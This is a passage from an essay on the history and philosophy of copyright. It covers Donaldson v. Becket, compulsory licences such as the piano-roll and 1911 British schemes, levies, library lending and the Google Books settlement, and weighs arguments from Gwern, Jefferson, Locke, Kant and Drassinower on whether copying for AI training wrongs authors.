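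The opponents of perpetual copyright objected to the owner's power to refuse as well as to high prices. Lord Camden, a former Lord Chancellor, gave the most famous speech against the booksellers. He said that learning should be "as free and general as air or water" and that a perpetual right would let booksellers charge whatever they liked. He also asked whether the buyer of a book could lend it, rent it out or translate it under such a right. The common law had not settled these questions. Lord Effingham warned that a government minister could buy the rights to a hostile pamphlet, print twenty copies and keep everyone else from reading it. A cap on the pamphlet's price would not have prevented this, because the minister did not want to sell it.

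The Lords overturned the order against Donaldson. Tallmo's record names 21 peers who voted with him and 11 who voted against. They voted only on the order, not on where copyright came from. The traditional view is that authors once had a perpetual right and that the Statute of Anne ended it. This view rests on reports that eleven judges who advised the House took that position by six votes to five. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, argues that the reports got one judge's opinion wrong. By his count, most of the judges thought the perpetual right had survived the statute. In his account, the peers overruled the judges because they did not believe the right had ever existed.

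The legal scholar H. Tomás Gómez-Arostegui once held much the same view but changed his mind after reading every report of the case he could find. *What is the Point of Copyright History?* (Cooper and Deazley, 2016) summarises his objection, which is that nobody misreported the judges and that the Lords as a body never decided the origin of copyright. If he is right, the case cannot show that Parliament invented authors' rights in 1710. It did establish that a bookseller could not use a common-law right to stop others from reprinting a published book once the statutory term had ended.

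Parliament did allow some perpetual rights. In 1775 it gave Oxford and Cambridge the permanent right to print books that authors had given them. The universities had to use the revenue for education, and they would forfeit the right to a book if they sold that right.

### The United States, France and the Berne Convention

The US Constitution of 1787 gave Congress the power to grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for "limited times", with the stated purpose of promoting science and the useful arts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *U.S. Copyright Beginnings* explains that "science" then meant knowledge in general.

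Congress passed its first copyright law in 1790 and borrowed heavily from the Statute of Anne. The new law covered maps, charts and books for fourteen years, with another fourteen if the author was still alive and registered again. Only citizens and residents qualified, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Act of 1790* shows. For the next century, American publishers could reprint British novels without asking or paying.

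French revolutionaries gave authors a more prominent place. A 1791 law barred theatres from staging a living playwright's work without written consent. Isaac Le Chapelier, who presented it, called a writer's work the most sacred and personal of all property, but added that publication gave the public a share in it. A second law, in 1793, gave writers, composers and artists the exclusive right to sell copies of their works for life, and their heirs the same right for ten more years. Both laws were also trade reforms, replacing old royal privileges that the revolution had abolished, including the national theatre's monopoly. French courts later developed moral rights, which an author keeps even after selling the right to make copies.

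These laws did little for authors whose readers lived abroad. In 1886 ten countries signed the Berne Convention, which requires each member to protect other members' authors as it protects its own. It also gave authors control over translations, at first for only ten years after publication. A revision in 1908 extended this control to the full copyright term and abolished registration as a condition of protection. By 1928 the convention favoured a term of the author's life plus 50 years, and in 1948 it made that the minimum, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A Timeline of Copyright Duration*. The United States did not join until 1989.

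### Longer terms and wider rights

Lawmakers extended the term of copyright in steps. In the twentieth century, Britain and the United States both switched from counting the term mainly from publication to counting it from the author's death. The US figures up to 1976 come from the Berkman Klein Center's *Brief History of U.S. Copyright Law*.

| Date | Place | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1530s | Venice | 10 years, for works with a privilege |
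| 1710 | Britain | 14 years, plus 14 if the author was alive |
| 1790 | United States | 14 years, plus 14 if the author was alive |
| 1793 | France | Life plus 10 years |
| 1831 | United States | 28 years, plus 14 on renewal |
| 1842 | Britain | Life plus 7 years, or 42 years if longer |
| 1909 | United States | 28 years, plus 28 on renewal |
| 1911 | Britain | Life plus 50 years |
| 1976 | United States | Life plus 50 years |
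| 1990s | Britain and United States | Life plus 70 years |

Richard Kadrey published *Sandman Slim* in 2009. Under current US law, its copyright will last until 70 years after his death, whereas under the 1790 Act it would have expired by 2037 at the latest. If a thirty-year-old publishes a novel today and lives to eighty, its copyright will last about 120 years, more than four times the 28-year maximum in the 1790 Act.

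The law also expanded to cover more kinds of work. Congress added prints in 1802, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The 19th Century*. It added plays in 1856, photographs in 1865 and works of art in 1870, and extended copyright to foreign authors in 1891, according to Express Permissions' *Dates in United States Copyright*. Sound recordings and software were added in the twentieth century.

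The most important change for AI training was that copyright owners could forbid more uses of their works. Early copyright mostly prevented reprinting. In 1853 Harriet Beecher Stowe sued over an unauthorised German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and a US court ruled that a translation was not a copy of her book. In 1870 Congress let authors reserve the right to translate or dramatise their works. Copyright now covers many kinds of adaptation, as well as copies in almost any lasting form, including computer files. As copyright grew, US judges developed fair use to excuse some of the copying it would otherwise have forbidden.

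Authors also have to do much less to obtain protection. Under the 1790 Act, anyone could reprint a book that its author had not registered. Since 1978, US copyright has begun automatically when someone records an original work in a lasting form, even if the author never publishes it or wants to sell it. A developer who scrapes the web therefore copies mostly protected material, including blog posts and holiday photographs whose owners may never have thought about copyright.

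The legal record supports part of the argument from history. General bans on copying books are only a few centuries old, and they began largely to regulate the printing trade, often at the request of printers and booksellers. Trade regulation does not fully explain them, since authors' claims also appeared early, in the Venetian decree of 1545 and in Mansfield's judgment. "Narrow" describes the law of 1710 much better than today's law. The Statute of Anne would have allowed a scholar to buy a book and copy it out by hand to study its grammar, whereas a developer who scans a book today to train a model makes a copy that the copyright owner can forbid, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

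## When has the law set a price instead of a ban?

As copyright grew, some officials looked for ways to pay authors without letting them or their publishers forbid every copy. Britain made an early attempt in its colonies in 1847. Few Canadians could afford new British books, and the law barred them from importing the cheap reprints sold across the American border. The Foreign Reprints Act let the reprints in if the importer paid a duty meant for the copyright owner in Britain. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Royal Commission's Report on Copyright (1878)*, reports that little of this money reached copyright owners. Smugglers could cross anywhere along a 3,000-mile border, and in 1869 a Board of Trade official called the scheme "a complete failure".

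### The royalty plan of 1878

Canadian legislators then asked the British government to let Canadian publishers reprint British books if they paid a similar duty. The government refused, but the idea came up again before a Royal Commission that reviewed all of copyright law between 1876 and 1878.

Robert Macfie, a sugar refiner and former MP who also campaigned against patents, proposed a royalty plan to the commission. In one version the commissioners put to witnesses, an author kept the sole right to a book for about three years. After that, anyone could reprint it by paying the author 10% of the retail price. Macfie also wanted reprints to follow the original text unless the author agreed to a change.

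Two senior civil servants made the economic case. Sir Louis Mallet, a commissioner who had helped to negotiate free-trade treaties, argued that property exists to deal with natural scarcity. Printers can copy a published text without limit, so he thought copyright created a scarcity where there was none. He accepted that authors might write less if nobody paid them, so he wanted to secure their income while letting publishers compete. Thomas Farrer, the head of the Board of Trade's staff, reported that in Canada the English edition of Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *Pausanias the Spartan* cost 13s. 4d., while the authorised Canadian edition cost just over 3s. Farrer knew of no practicable way to restrict the monopoly other than the royalty system, but he called it "a great experiment" and did not recommend adopting it in full straight away.

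The philosopher Herbert Spencer gave detailed evidence against the plan. He had published at his own expense, lost about £1,200, and taken 24 years to recover it. By 1877 he was keeping roughly 30 to 40% of the price of each copy. Spencer calculated that if a rival halved the price of his *First Principles* and paid him 10%, 8,000 copies would have to sell to earn him what 1,000 already did, which he thought impossible for a work of philosophy. Few authors financed their own books, so few had as much to lose per copy. But Spencer argued that authors who sold their copyrights would suffer too, because a publisher who bore the whole loss on a failure but had to share a success with reprinters would offer less for the manuscript.

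The novelist Anthony Trollope, who sat on the commission, suggested to Spencer that no single royalty could be fair to poetry, drama, fiction, science and history alike. Spencer agreed, and also compared the plan to the old laws that fixed the price of bread.

Other critics doubted that authors would be paid. The Spectator's *The Report of the Copyright Commission*, published in June 1878, predicted that "scores of needy men" would reprint any popular book and leave the author to sue bankrupts for the royalty. The magazine also objected that authors would lose control over how their books looked. John Ruskin might have stopped publishing if his works had appeared on bad paper in gaudy gilt bindings. A better collection system could have solved the payment problem, but no royalty rate could have given authors control over the appearance of their books.

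The commission declined to recommend the plan and said that copyright should remain a proprietary right. It didn't examine the practical difficulties, so its refusal is weak evidence that a royalty would have failed. Only five of the fifteen commissioners signed the report without reservation, and Mallet refused to sign. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, however, the commissioners did recommend reprint licences where a colony had no adequate supply of a book. Four years later the prime minister, William Gladstone, wrote privately that authors might earn more if anyone could reprint a book for a royalty after a few months' head start.

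### Books and records in Britain, 1911

The UK Parliament eventually adopted a much narrower version in the *Copyright Act 1911*, which set the term of copyright at the author's life plus fifty years. From twenty-five years after the author's death, anyone could reprint a published work by giving notice and paying 10% of the selling price. For works already in copyright, the wait was thirty years. Under a separate clause, if a copyright owner kept a dead author's work from the public by refusing to republish it or allow performances, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a senior court, could order the owner to grant a licence.

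Robert Louis Stevenson's heirs received their royalties through stamps stuck inside his books. Stevenson died in December 1894, so the thirty years ran out at the end of 1924, and in 1925 the Society of Authors began issuing the stamps to publishers. Each was worth 10% of the retail price, or sixpence on a five-shilling book, and the society kept 15% of what it collected. 78rpm.nz's *R.L. Stevenson Copyright Stamps* puts the total at around a million stamps by 1944, when the copyright expired. Rules for such labels, printed with the Board of Trade's *The Copyright Royalty System (Mechanical Musical Instruments) Regulations, 1912* (1912), forbade any portrait of the sovereign, in case buyers mistook the royalty for a tax.

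Few other books seem to have needed the scheme. *A new era and new legislation*, a history of the Act, reports that about forty years later a government committee called the 10% rule redundant, because publishers usually brought out cheap editions long before it applied. Nobody had ever asked the Privy Council for a licence. The Stevenson stamps suggest that "redundant" was slightly too strong, but most books stop selling long before their authors have been dead for 25 years.

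The licence for recordings mattered far more. English judges had ruled in 1899 that a perforated roll for a mechanical piano did not infringe the copyright in sheet music, and record companies had paid composers nothing. The 1911 bill gave composers control over recordings for the first time. The companies asked for a compulsory licence in return, and a parliamentary committee added one against the advice of the government's experts. J. Drummond Robertson of the Gramophone Company argued in *The Times* that composers had contributed nothing to the new technology and that the licence would prevent a monopoly. The playwright George Bernard Shaw replied that manufacturers were getting their way because they "are rich and can bully Governments".

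The final terms, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, let any company record a piece for a royalty once the composer had allowed one recording. The royalty was 2.5% of the retail price at first and 5% after two years, with a minimum of a halfpenny per work. After seven years the Board of Trade could hold a public inquiry and propose a new rate, which needed Parliament's approval. Parliament confirmed an increase to 6.25% in 1928 and abolished the licence in 1988.

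### Two cents a roll

American composers started from the same position. By 1902 Americans owned more than 70,000 player pianos, which played music from perforated paper rolls, and manufacturers were making over a million rolls a year. A music publisher, White-Smith, sued the maker of the Apollo player piano over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe".

In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Justice Day wrote for the Supreme Court that a copy of a musical composition is "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Even the people who made piano rolls could not read them as music, so the Court held that the rolls were not copies. Day acknowledged that manufacturers might be using compositions without paying for them, but left the problem to Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reluctantly agreed with the result, which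 he thought gave copyright less scope than its purpose required.

Before composers had a right over recordings, Aeolian, the largest maker of player pianos, signed contracts with many music publishers for the sole use of their catalogues if such a right came into being. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* raises the possibility that the lawsuit was a test case with a willing defendant. To prevent a monopoly, Congress in 1909 combined the new right with the country's first compulsory licence instead of making it exclusive. Once the owner had allowed one recording of a song, anyone could make another for two cents a copy.

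Marybeth Peters, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, told Congress that companies rarely used the statutory licence because its paperwork was so demanding (Peters, 2004, *Statement of Marybeth Peters*). They negotiated with publishers instead, in later decades mostly through the Harry Fox Agency, which publishers set up in 1927. But no company would pay more than two cents for a song when it could get the song for that price under the statutory licence, so the statutory rate became a ceiling on private deals.

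The rate stayed at two cents until 1 January 1978. The official US consumer price index begins in 1913, when it averaged 9.9, and it had reached 62.5 by January 1978. Two cents had therefore lost about 84% of its value since 1913, and slightly more since 1909. Section 115 of the revised Copyright Act raised the rate to 2.75 cents or half a cent per minute of playing time, whichever was more. Congress would have had to set it at 12.6 cents to restore its 1913 value.

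Britain largely avoided this problem by using a percentage, since the royalty rose with the price of records. But governments can have reasons to keep a royalty low that have little to do with what the music is worth. Canada wrote a royalty of two cents per side of a record into its law in 1921 and still had that rate in 1980. *The Mechanical Reproduction of Musical Works in Canada* (Berthiaume and Keon, 1980), a study for the Canadian government, advised against changing to a percentage, partly because over 90% of any increase would go to foreign copyright holders.

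When the Register of Copyrights proposed ending the licence in 1961, American publishers and composers argued for keeping it despite the low rate, because they had built their business around it and feared disruption. After 1978 a tribunal could adjust the rate, but the rate still stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 until 2023, when it rose to 12. *Compulsory License White Paper* (2023), a polemic against the system, accuses the three largest record labels of using trade associations to keep the rate frozen.

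Streaming created a different problem, which was finding the people to pay. In 2018 Congress replaced song-by-song licences for digital services with a blanket licence and set up a body to distribute the royalties. In 2021 streaming companies handed this body about $424 million in unpaid royalties that they had not matched to songwriters or publishers.

### Levies on tapes and discs

A levy replaces licences for individual works. In 1955 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people needed permission to tape music at home, but nobody could check what they did there. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, wanted shops to ask for identity cards from anyone who bought a tape recorder. The court refused in 1964 because of the intrusion into private homes. The following year, legislators made private copying lawful and charged manufacturers up to 5% of the price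 of each recorder. They extended the levy to blank tapes in 1985. Societies such as GEMA divided the money using sales and broadcast figures, since they had no record of what people had taped.

A levy on blank media is cheap to run but imprecise. Someone who used a tape to record his children paid the same as someone who copied albums. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not charge its levy on discs and equipment that businesses plainly bought for purposes other than private copying.

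A levy can also become outdated as technology changes. In 1992 Congress put a charge of 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank digital media, and fixed each group's share of the proceeds in the statute. The law exempted computers. In 1999 an appeals court held that the law didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive. The levy therefore didn't apply to the devices on which most people later stored their music.

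A levy can also be set at zero, but a government may have to justify that. In 2014 Britain legalised private copying with no levy, arguing that such copying did authors little or no harm. The High Court struck the rule down in 2015 because the government's evidence did not support that claim.

### Payments for library loans

Copyright law traditionally let libraries lend the books they bought, and authors complained that hundreds of people could read one purchased copy. Denmark began compensating authors in 1946. In Britain, the novelist John Brophy suggested in 1951 that borrowers pay a penny a loan. His daughter Brigid Brophy and other writers later campaigned for the state to pay instead, and Parliament agreed in 1979.

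The British government sets aside a fixed sum each year to pay authors for library loans. Officials use a sample of libraries to estimate how often people borrowed each registered book, then divide the money in proportion. The first payments, in 1984, came to about a penny a loan. No author can receive more than £6,600 a year, which leaves more for less popular writers. But because the sum is fixed, authors as a group earn nothing extra when people borrow more. Ministers can also cut the fund.

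British authors had never had a veto over lending, so they gave none up for this money. The lack of a veto also made it easier to limit payments to certain nationalities or languages, as several countries have done. In 1992 the EU gave authors an exclusive lending right but allowed member states to replace it with payment. Belgium then charged libraries one euro a year for each adult borrower. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in 2011 because the fee did not depend on how many works a library lent.

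### Nordic extended collective licences

Around 1960, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Norway introduced a scheme for broadcasting in which the parties negotiate the price. They later extended it to photocopying in schools. A school authority signs a contract with an organisation that represents many of the country's authors in the field. The law then applies the contract to authors who never joined. These authors can claim payment on similar terms, and under most of these laws they can also withdraw their works. Some of the laws provide for mediation or arbitration if the two sides cannot agree on a fee.

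Norway's National Library has used such a contract since 2009 to put most twentieth-century Norwegian books online. Anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read some 250,000 of them, and the library pays authors and publishers roughly a third of a krone per page each year. Individual deals would have been almost impossible because many of the copyright owners are hard to find.

These schemes work poorly for authors who have never heard of the contract. A French law of 2012 let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the chance to object was not enough, because the law did not ensure that each author learned of the plan. The Nordic schemes depend on organisations that most authors in a small country know and many have joined. Few countries have such organisations for every kind of work.

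### Courtesy of the trade

Publishers have sometimes paid for works they could legally copy for free. Until 1891, American firms could reprint British books without paying, but the first firm to reprint a book soon faced rivals selling the same text for less. The leading firms limited this competition through a custom they called "courtesy of the trade". A firm that had announced a foreign book first, or had published the author before, expected the others not to reprint that author's work. It often paid for early proofs, which gave it a few days' lead. Harper & Brothers paid Charles Dickens at least £1,000 for *Great Expectations*. Spencer earned American royalties from D. Appleton while he was arguing in London against compulsory royalties.

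The publisher decided how much to pay, and less famous authors often got nothing. None of them could stop a reprint. Under the custom, publishers granted one another a private exclusive right and enforced it by publishing cheap editions of an offender's books. In 1865 a federal court refused to treat it as legal property.

The custom held up while a fairly small group of firms expected to keep dealing with one another. In the 1870s, newcomers such as George Munro's Seaside Library began selling British novels for ten or twenty cents. They paid authors little or nothing and had no list of their own for the old firms to retaliate against. Once the custom stopped protecting them, many established publishers began to support copyright for foreign authors.

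### The Google Books settlement

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the next year. In 2008 the parties proposed a settlement that would have created a licensing system for millions of books.

Google would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned and money to start a registry to find copyright owners. It could then have sold online access to out-of-print books, keeping 37% of the revenue and giving the owners the rest. The case was a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the settlement would have bound every owner in the class who did not opt out, including those nobody could find.

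Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He recognised that it would benefit readers and writers whose books had been forgotten. But about 6,800 copyright owners had opted out, and hundreds of people and organisations had written to the court, most of them to object. Chin held that the deal went far beyond the lawsuit, which concerned scanning and short extracts, not the sale of whole books. It would also have given Google an advantage over competitors who had not copied books without permission. He thought that Congress, not private parties, should decide what to do about books whose owners could not be found, and suggested that an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections. The parties never agreed on one. The courts later ruled that the scanning and extracts were fair use, so Google owed nothing for them.

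### When set prices worked

These schemes differed in who set the price and in how much control they left to owners.

| Scheme | Who set the price | What the owner could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| British royalty plan of 1878 (rejected) | Parliament | First publication |
| US recording licence, 1909 | Congress | The first recording |
| British book licence, 1911 | Parliament | Reprints until 25 years after the author's death |
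| German levy, 1965 | Legislators | No private copying |
| British library lending | Government | No loans |
| Nordic extended licences | Authors' organisations and users | Usually any use, by opting out |
| Courtesy of the trade | The American publisher | Only the sale of early proofs |
| Google Books settlement (rejected) | The parties to the lawsuit | Display and sale, by opting out |

Many of the schemes that lasted paid authors for uses they could not previously control. Composers had no right over recordings before 1909 in the United States and 1911 in Britain, British authors had none over library loans, and German composers had a right over home taping that they could not enforce. A set price for AI training would resemble these cases if courts find that training is fair use, because authors would then have no right to refuse it. If training requires permission, the same price would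 take away an existing right, as the royalty plan of 1878 would have done.

Setting a price was also easier when the uses were similar. Two cents per song was crude, but a recording company used every song in roughly the same way. Books, as Trollope objected, varied far more in cost and readership. Collection worked best when a few identifiable companies or public bodies paid, as with record companies and libraries. The colonial duty failed because smugglers could avoid it. AI developers are closer to record companies in this respect, at least while only a few firms train the largest models.

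The Australian Law Reform Commission's *What is a statutory licence?* cites another explanation for compulsory licences besides the cost of bargaining with every owner. The legal scholar Jane Ginsburg thinks their real purpose is to weaken the owner's monopoly power, often for the benefit of an "infant industry". The piano-roll licence fits her description well, since Congress was worried about Aeolian gaining a monopoly rather than about the cost of bargaining. The Norwegian library contract fits the cost explanation better, but it shows that legislators can deal with missing owners and still let the others withdraw.

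### What the Berne Convention allows

The Berne Convention lets its members replace permission with payment only in certain cases. It accepted a set price for recorded music in 1908, when, as Berthiaume and Keon explain, the Berlin revision gave composers a right over recordings but let each country attach conditions that applied only within its borders. Under the current text, a country may license new recordings of a song once the song's author has allowed one, but it must ensure fair payment. A similar clause covers broadcasting, and an appendix lets developing countries license some translations and reprints, mainly for teaching.

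No clause of the Berne Convention mentions AI training, so a licence for it would probably have to rely on the general test for copying that members added in 1967. Under this test, a country may permit copying only in special cases, and the copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Using photocopying as an example, the delegates who adopted the test thought that a company might make a fairly large number of copies if the law required fair payment, but that a very large number would conflict with normal exploitation. Payment can therefore make up for some harm to authors, but a country may not permit a use that takes over their ordinary market, even if the law requires payment. Whether India's proposed licence for training would pass the test depends partly on whether selling works for training has become a normal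 way to exploit them.

The Berne Convention protects foreign works and lets each country treat its own authors less generously, but few governments want to give foreigners better terms than their own citizens. When the United States joined in 1989, Congress replaced its compulsory licence for jukeboxes, which had no basis in the convention, with negotiated licences.

The World Trade Organization can also enforce a version of the 1967 test. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled that the United States had broken it by letting many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. Congress left the law in place, and the US government paid $3.3 million to a fund for European musicians to cover three years of the exemption.

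## Does the short history of copyright show that copying is not wrong?

At different times, governments have ignored copying, banned it and allowed it for a fee. Some critics of copyright conclude that copying is not wrong in itself, and that authors have no moral claim against AI developers beyond the rights legislators find useful to grant. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Copyright & AI*, calls copyright "a legal gimmick invented recently for narrow pragmatic purposes", first to censor the public and then to subsidise research and creative work. Gwern suggests that if authors had a basic human right to control copies, people would hardly have overlooked it until a few centuries ago.

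### The argument from history

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. For most of history, no general rule stopped people from copying a published work.
2. Governments that later banned copying did so for narrow practical reasons, such as censorship, trade policy and the encouragement of new books.
3. If copying without permission were wrong in itself, people would have recognised the wrong long before they had those reasons.
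4. So copying without permission is not wrong in itself, and copyright is only a tool.
5. Governments should use a tool only where it serves its purpose.
6. So the only question about AI training is whether restricting it, or charging for it, would promote science and the arts.

Gwern does not conclude that developers should always be free to copy. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image model has no complaint under this test, because competition is supposed to push artists to do better. But a chatbot that fetches and summarises today's newspaper could replace a subscription. Gwern thinks this could cut off the money that pays for reporting, and calls it a serious concern for copyright law.

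Step 1 holds for published books but not for all creative work, since Andaman Islanders and Nuu-chah-nulth families restricted who could sing a song. Step 2 is only partly true, because authors made claims of their own soon after printing began. Step 2 also matters less than it seems to, because people can adopt a good rule for a bad reason. Venice began requiring authors' consent to publication in 1545, probably to help it find heretics, but a printer should still ask a poet before publishing his love letters.

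Gwern also relies on the US Constitution, which gives progress as the only purpose of copyright. That may limit what Congress can do, but it does not settle whether copying wrongs a novelist, and other countries' laws give other reasons for copyright. Article 27 of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes close to making copyright a human right, though Gwern jokes that neither God nor the United Nations instituted it as one. The article says that authors have a right to protection of the "moral and material interests" in their work. But the declaration dates from 1948, so it is not evidence that the right is timeless.

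Step 3 is the weakest, because people can overlook a serious wrong for thousands of years, especially when those who write the laws profit from it. Roman law did not ban copying books, but it also let people own the slaves who copied them. Many societies permitted slavery for most of recorded history, and Britain abolished it in most of its colonies only in the 1830s. The late ban does not show that slavery was harmless before then.

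A defender of the argument can answer that enslaved people always objected to slavery, whereas ancient authors rarely objected to copying. Martial complained that Fidentinus claimed to have written Martial's poems, not that he circulated them. This argument is better because it relies on the views of the supposed victims rather than those of legislators. But it applies only to slow copying by hand, because authors such as Pietro Francesco of Ravenna objected soon after printing arrived.

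New technology can create new wrongs. Nobody could secretly record a telephone call before telephones existed, but the short history of laws against doing so does not make it acceptable. For the same reason, publishers should not assume that a rule made for printing presses must also apply to AI training.

### Jefferson on ideas

Critics of copyright, including Gwern, often quote Thomas Jefferson's 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson. Jefferson wrote that an idea, once divulged, belongs to everyone who receives it. Nobody has less of it because others have it too, just as a candle keeps burning when someone lights another from it. He concluded that inventions cannot naturally be property, and that society may grant inventors exclusive rights to encourage them, or decline to, without anyone having grounds to complain.

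Jefferson's letter to McPherson concerns a patent, not copyright. McPherson had asked about Oliver Evans's patent on flour-mill machinery, and Jefferson argued at length that Evans's elevator, a string of buckets on a strap, was an ancient device for raising water. Copyright does not cover ideas, so a reader who learns something from a novel already has the freedom Jefferson was defending. His candle comparison also applies to a book's text, since a pirate who reprints a novel does not take away the author's manuscript.

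Jefferson said much the same about land. He wrote that no individual has a natural right to a separate acre and that "Stable ownership is the gift of social law". Anyone who uses the letter to dismiss copyright as a mere convention must therefore say the same about owning a farm. Most people think a trespasser wrongs the farmer, even though legislators could have written the rules of ownership differently. Infringing copyright could likewise wrong an author. Still, one reason to let people own land exclusively is that two farmers cannot both plant the same acre. That reason does not apply to texts, because any number of people can read the same book, so exclusive rights in texts need their own justification.

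Jefferson also argued from history. As far as he knew, England had been the only country with a general law granting exclusive rights in ideas until the United States copied it, and he thought countries without such a law were just as inventive. (Venice had in fact passed a general patent law in 1474.) Yet when a millwright installed Evans's machines in Jefferson's own mill and Evans's agent asked for the patent price, Jefferson paid it. He did not believe the law required him to pay, but he wanted to encourage useful inventions.

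### What survives of the argument

The history does refute the claim that copyright only puts a timeless rule against theft into law. Legislators chose to lengthen copyright and extend it to new uses, so people who want it to cover training need a better reason than tradition.

But the history cannot show that no good reason exists. Step 4 does not follow from the steps before it, and without step 4 there is no basis for saying that progress is the only question. Someone can accept the whole history and still hold that copying a novel without permission wrongs its author, though to defend that position they have to explain what the wrong is.

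### Locke on labour

One explanation starts from the author's work. John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) made labour the basic source of private property, as Kawohl explains in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books"*. People own their labour, so someone who clears and plants unowned land comes to own it. By analogy, a novelist who spends three years on a book owns it, and anyone who copies it takes what she made. Justice Aston made a similar argument in *Millar v. Taylor*.

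The best objection is that a novelist still has her book after a pirate copies it, unlike a farmer whose crop is stolen. She may lose sales, but a rival who writes a better novel can also reduce her sales without wronging her. Her property right would also stop other people from using their own paper and presses as they like. Locke's followers can reply that a pirate benefits from her work without contributing to it, whereas the rival does his own work. That complaint is fair, but it supports a claim to part of the pirate's gain more clearly than a right to forbid the copy. But if the novel is property in the same way as a field, payment is not enough, because Locke thought that even a government needed consent to take someone's property.

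The labour theory easily applies to copying even when no human reads the copy. Meta benefited from Kadrey's work when it trained on *Sandman Slim*, whether or not any employee opened the file. But a young novelist who learns from Kadrey also benefits from his work, and few people think she owes him more than the price of the book. Unless the theory can distinguish the two cases, it implies that ordinary learning is wrong.

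### Kant on speaking in another's name

Immanuel Kant, in *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (1785), rejected the property argument against reprinting, because an author keeps his thoughts however many people reprint them, and few buyers would agree to limits on what they could do with a book they had paid for. Kant instead treated a book as a speech that the author makes to the public and the publisher only delivers. The owner of a copy may do anything with it in his own name, even burn it in front of the author. But publishing the text makes the author speak and answer for the words, so it requires his agreement. Someone who reprints without it conducts the author's business against his will, and must give up the profits and compensate for any losses.

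On this theory, the pirate mainly injures the authorised publisher, to whom the author has handed over the business. The theory also protects much less than modern copyright. Kant thought anyone could copy and sell a drawing or a cast, because he regarded these as things, not speeches. He also thought anyone could translate a book, or rework it and publish the result under their own name.

German jurists mostly ignored Kant's speech theory. Josef Kohler, whom Kawohl quotes, called it "the fantastic concoction of a wholly unjuristic mind" in 1907. A more specific objection is that an accurate reprint only repeats what the author has already said to the public, and the pirate helps more people hear it. Kant argued that two publishers serving the same public would ruin each other, so an author who had authorised one could not have authorised the other. But that is an argument about money, and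 the speech theory was supposed not to rely on such arguments.

Training falls largely outside Kant's theory, because a developer who copies Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* into a dataset does not address anyone in Kadrey's name. A pirate site that offers the file to the public does address people in his name, and so does a company whose chatbot recites the novel to users. A company whose chatbot only paraphrases the novel probably does not, since Kant allowed reworkings.

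### Drassinower on compelled speech

Abraham Drassinower, a law professor at the University of Toronto, offers a modern version of this view. In *What's Wrong with Copying?*, Drassinower (2015) treats a work as an act of communication and infringement as the appropriation of another person's speech. In a separate paper, abstracted in York University's *Prof Drassinower On "Copyright Infringement As Compelled Speech"*, he describes the infringer as disposing of someone's speech without her authorisation. On this view, a pirate who publishes a poet's private verses wrongs her even if she loses no money, because he makes her address people she never chose to address.

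It follows that a person who copies a work without using it to communicate does the author no wrong. Borghi explains in *Copyright use and the many faces of property* that Drassinower does not count such copying as use of the work. The examples include a company that copied students' essays to detect plagiarism, and Google's scanning of books for its search engine. US courts excused both as fair use, but Drassinower thinks neither needed an excuse, because nobody used the essays or books as works. Other parts of copyright law also assume a human reader. Grimmelmann points out that courts judge whether one work is too similar to another by asking how an ordinary observer would perceive them.

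In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the law professor Jessica Silbey applied a later essay by Drassinower to AI and concluded that his reasoning would make training lawful even if the developer had downloaded millions of books without authorisation, and even if readers preferred the model's output. So a theory that condemns piracy whether or not the author loses anything by it gives the author no grounds to object to training.

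Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, gives a reason to doubt this result. People who call training "non-expressive" may mean that the model makes no use of authors' expressive choices, that its output is too different from any book to infringe, or that computers have no feelings about what they process. Brauneis argues that models do learn from authors' expressive choices. Their output usually avoids close similarity, but so does the work of a novelist who learned from the same books. Only the lack of feeling separates machines from human readers, and Brauneis thinks this should make no legal difference, because copyright protects books as a source of education as well as of pleasure. He argues that if feeling mattered, an employer could drug workers so that they felt nothing when they read, then copy every book in copyright for them without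 paying.

Drassinower could reply that the drugged workers still understand what the author is saying, whereas a computer adjusting a model's weights is not an audience. Brauneis's example is therefore a better objection to theories based on enjoyment than to one based on communication.

Borghi objects that the developer pays nothing for the books, on the grounds that it is not using them as works, and then claims exclusive control over the model it built from them. He compares this with the case of Moore, a leukaemia patient whose tissue researchers used to develop a patented cell line. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1990 that Moore did not own the cell line. Borghi's objection shows that the copier may not deserve exclusive control of the result, but not that the copying was wrong. It is weaker against developers who let anyone download their models.

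### What people dislike about copying

In *"No Fair, Copycat!"*, Olson and Shaw (2011) asked children to judge characters who either copied another person's drawing or made an original one. Children of about five or six and older thought less of the copier, but younger children did not. Few five-year-olds have heard of copyright, so these results count against the idea that people disapprove of copying only because the law forbids it. The children had still grown up around adults who disapproved of copying. They also objected to copying someone's idea, which copyright law allows.

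Adults often misunderstand what copyright is for. Mandel, Fast and Olson (2015), in *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy*, ran experiments on how Americans understand intellectual property law and found that the most common view was that the law exists to prevent plagiarism. Someone with this view might see nothing wrong with sharing a new film online under its director's name, which copyright law forbids, but condemn a novelist who copies a page from a forgotten Victorian author without saying so, which it allows.

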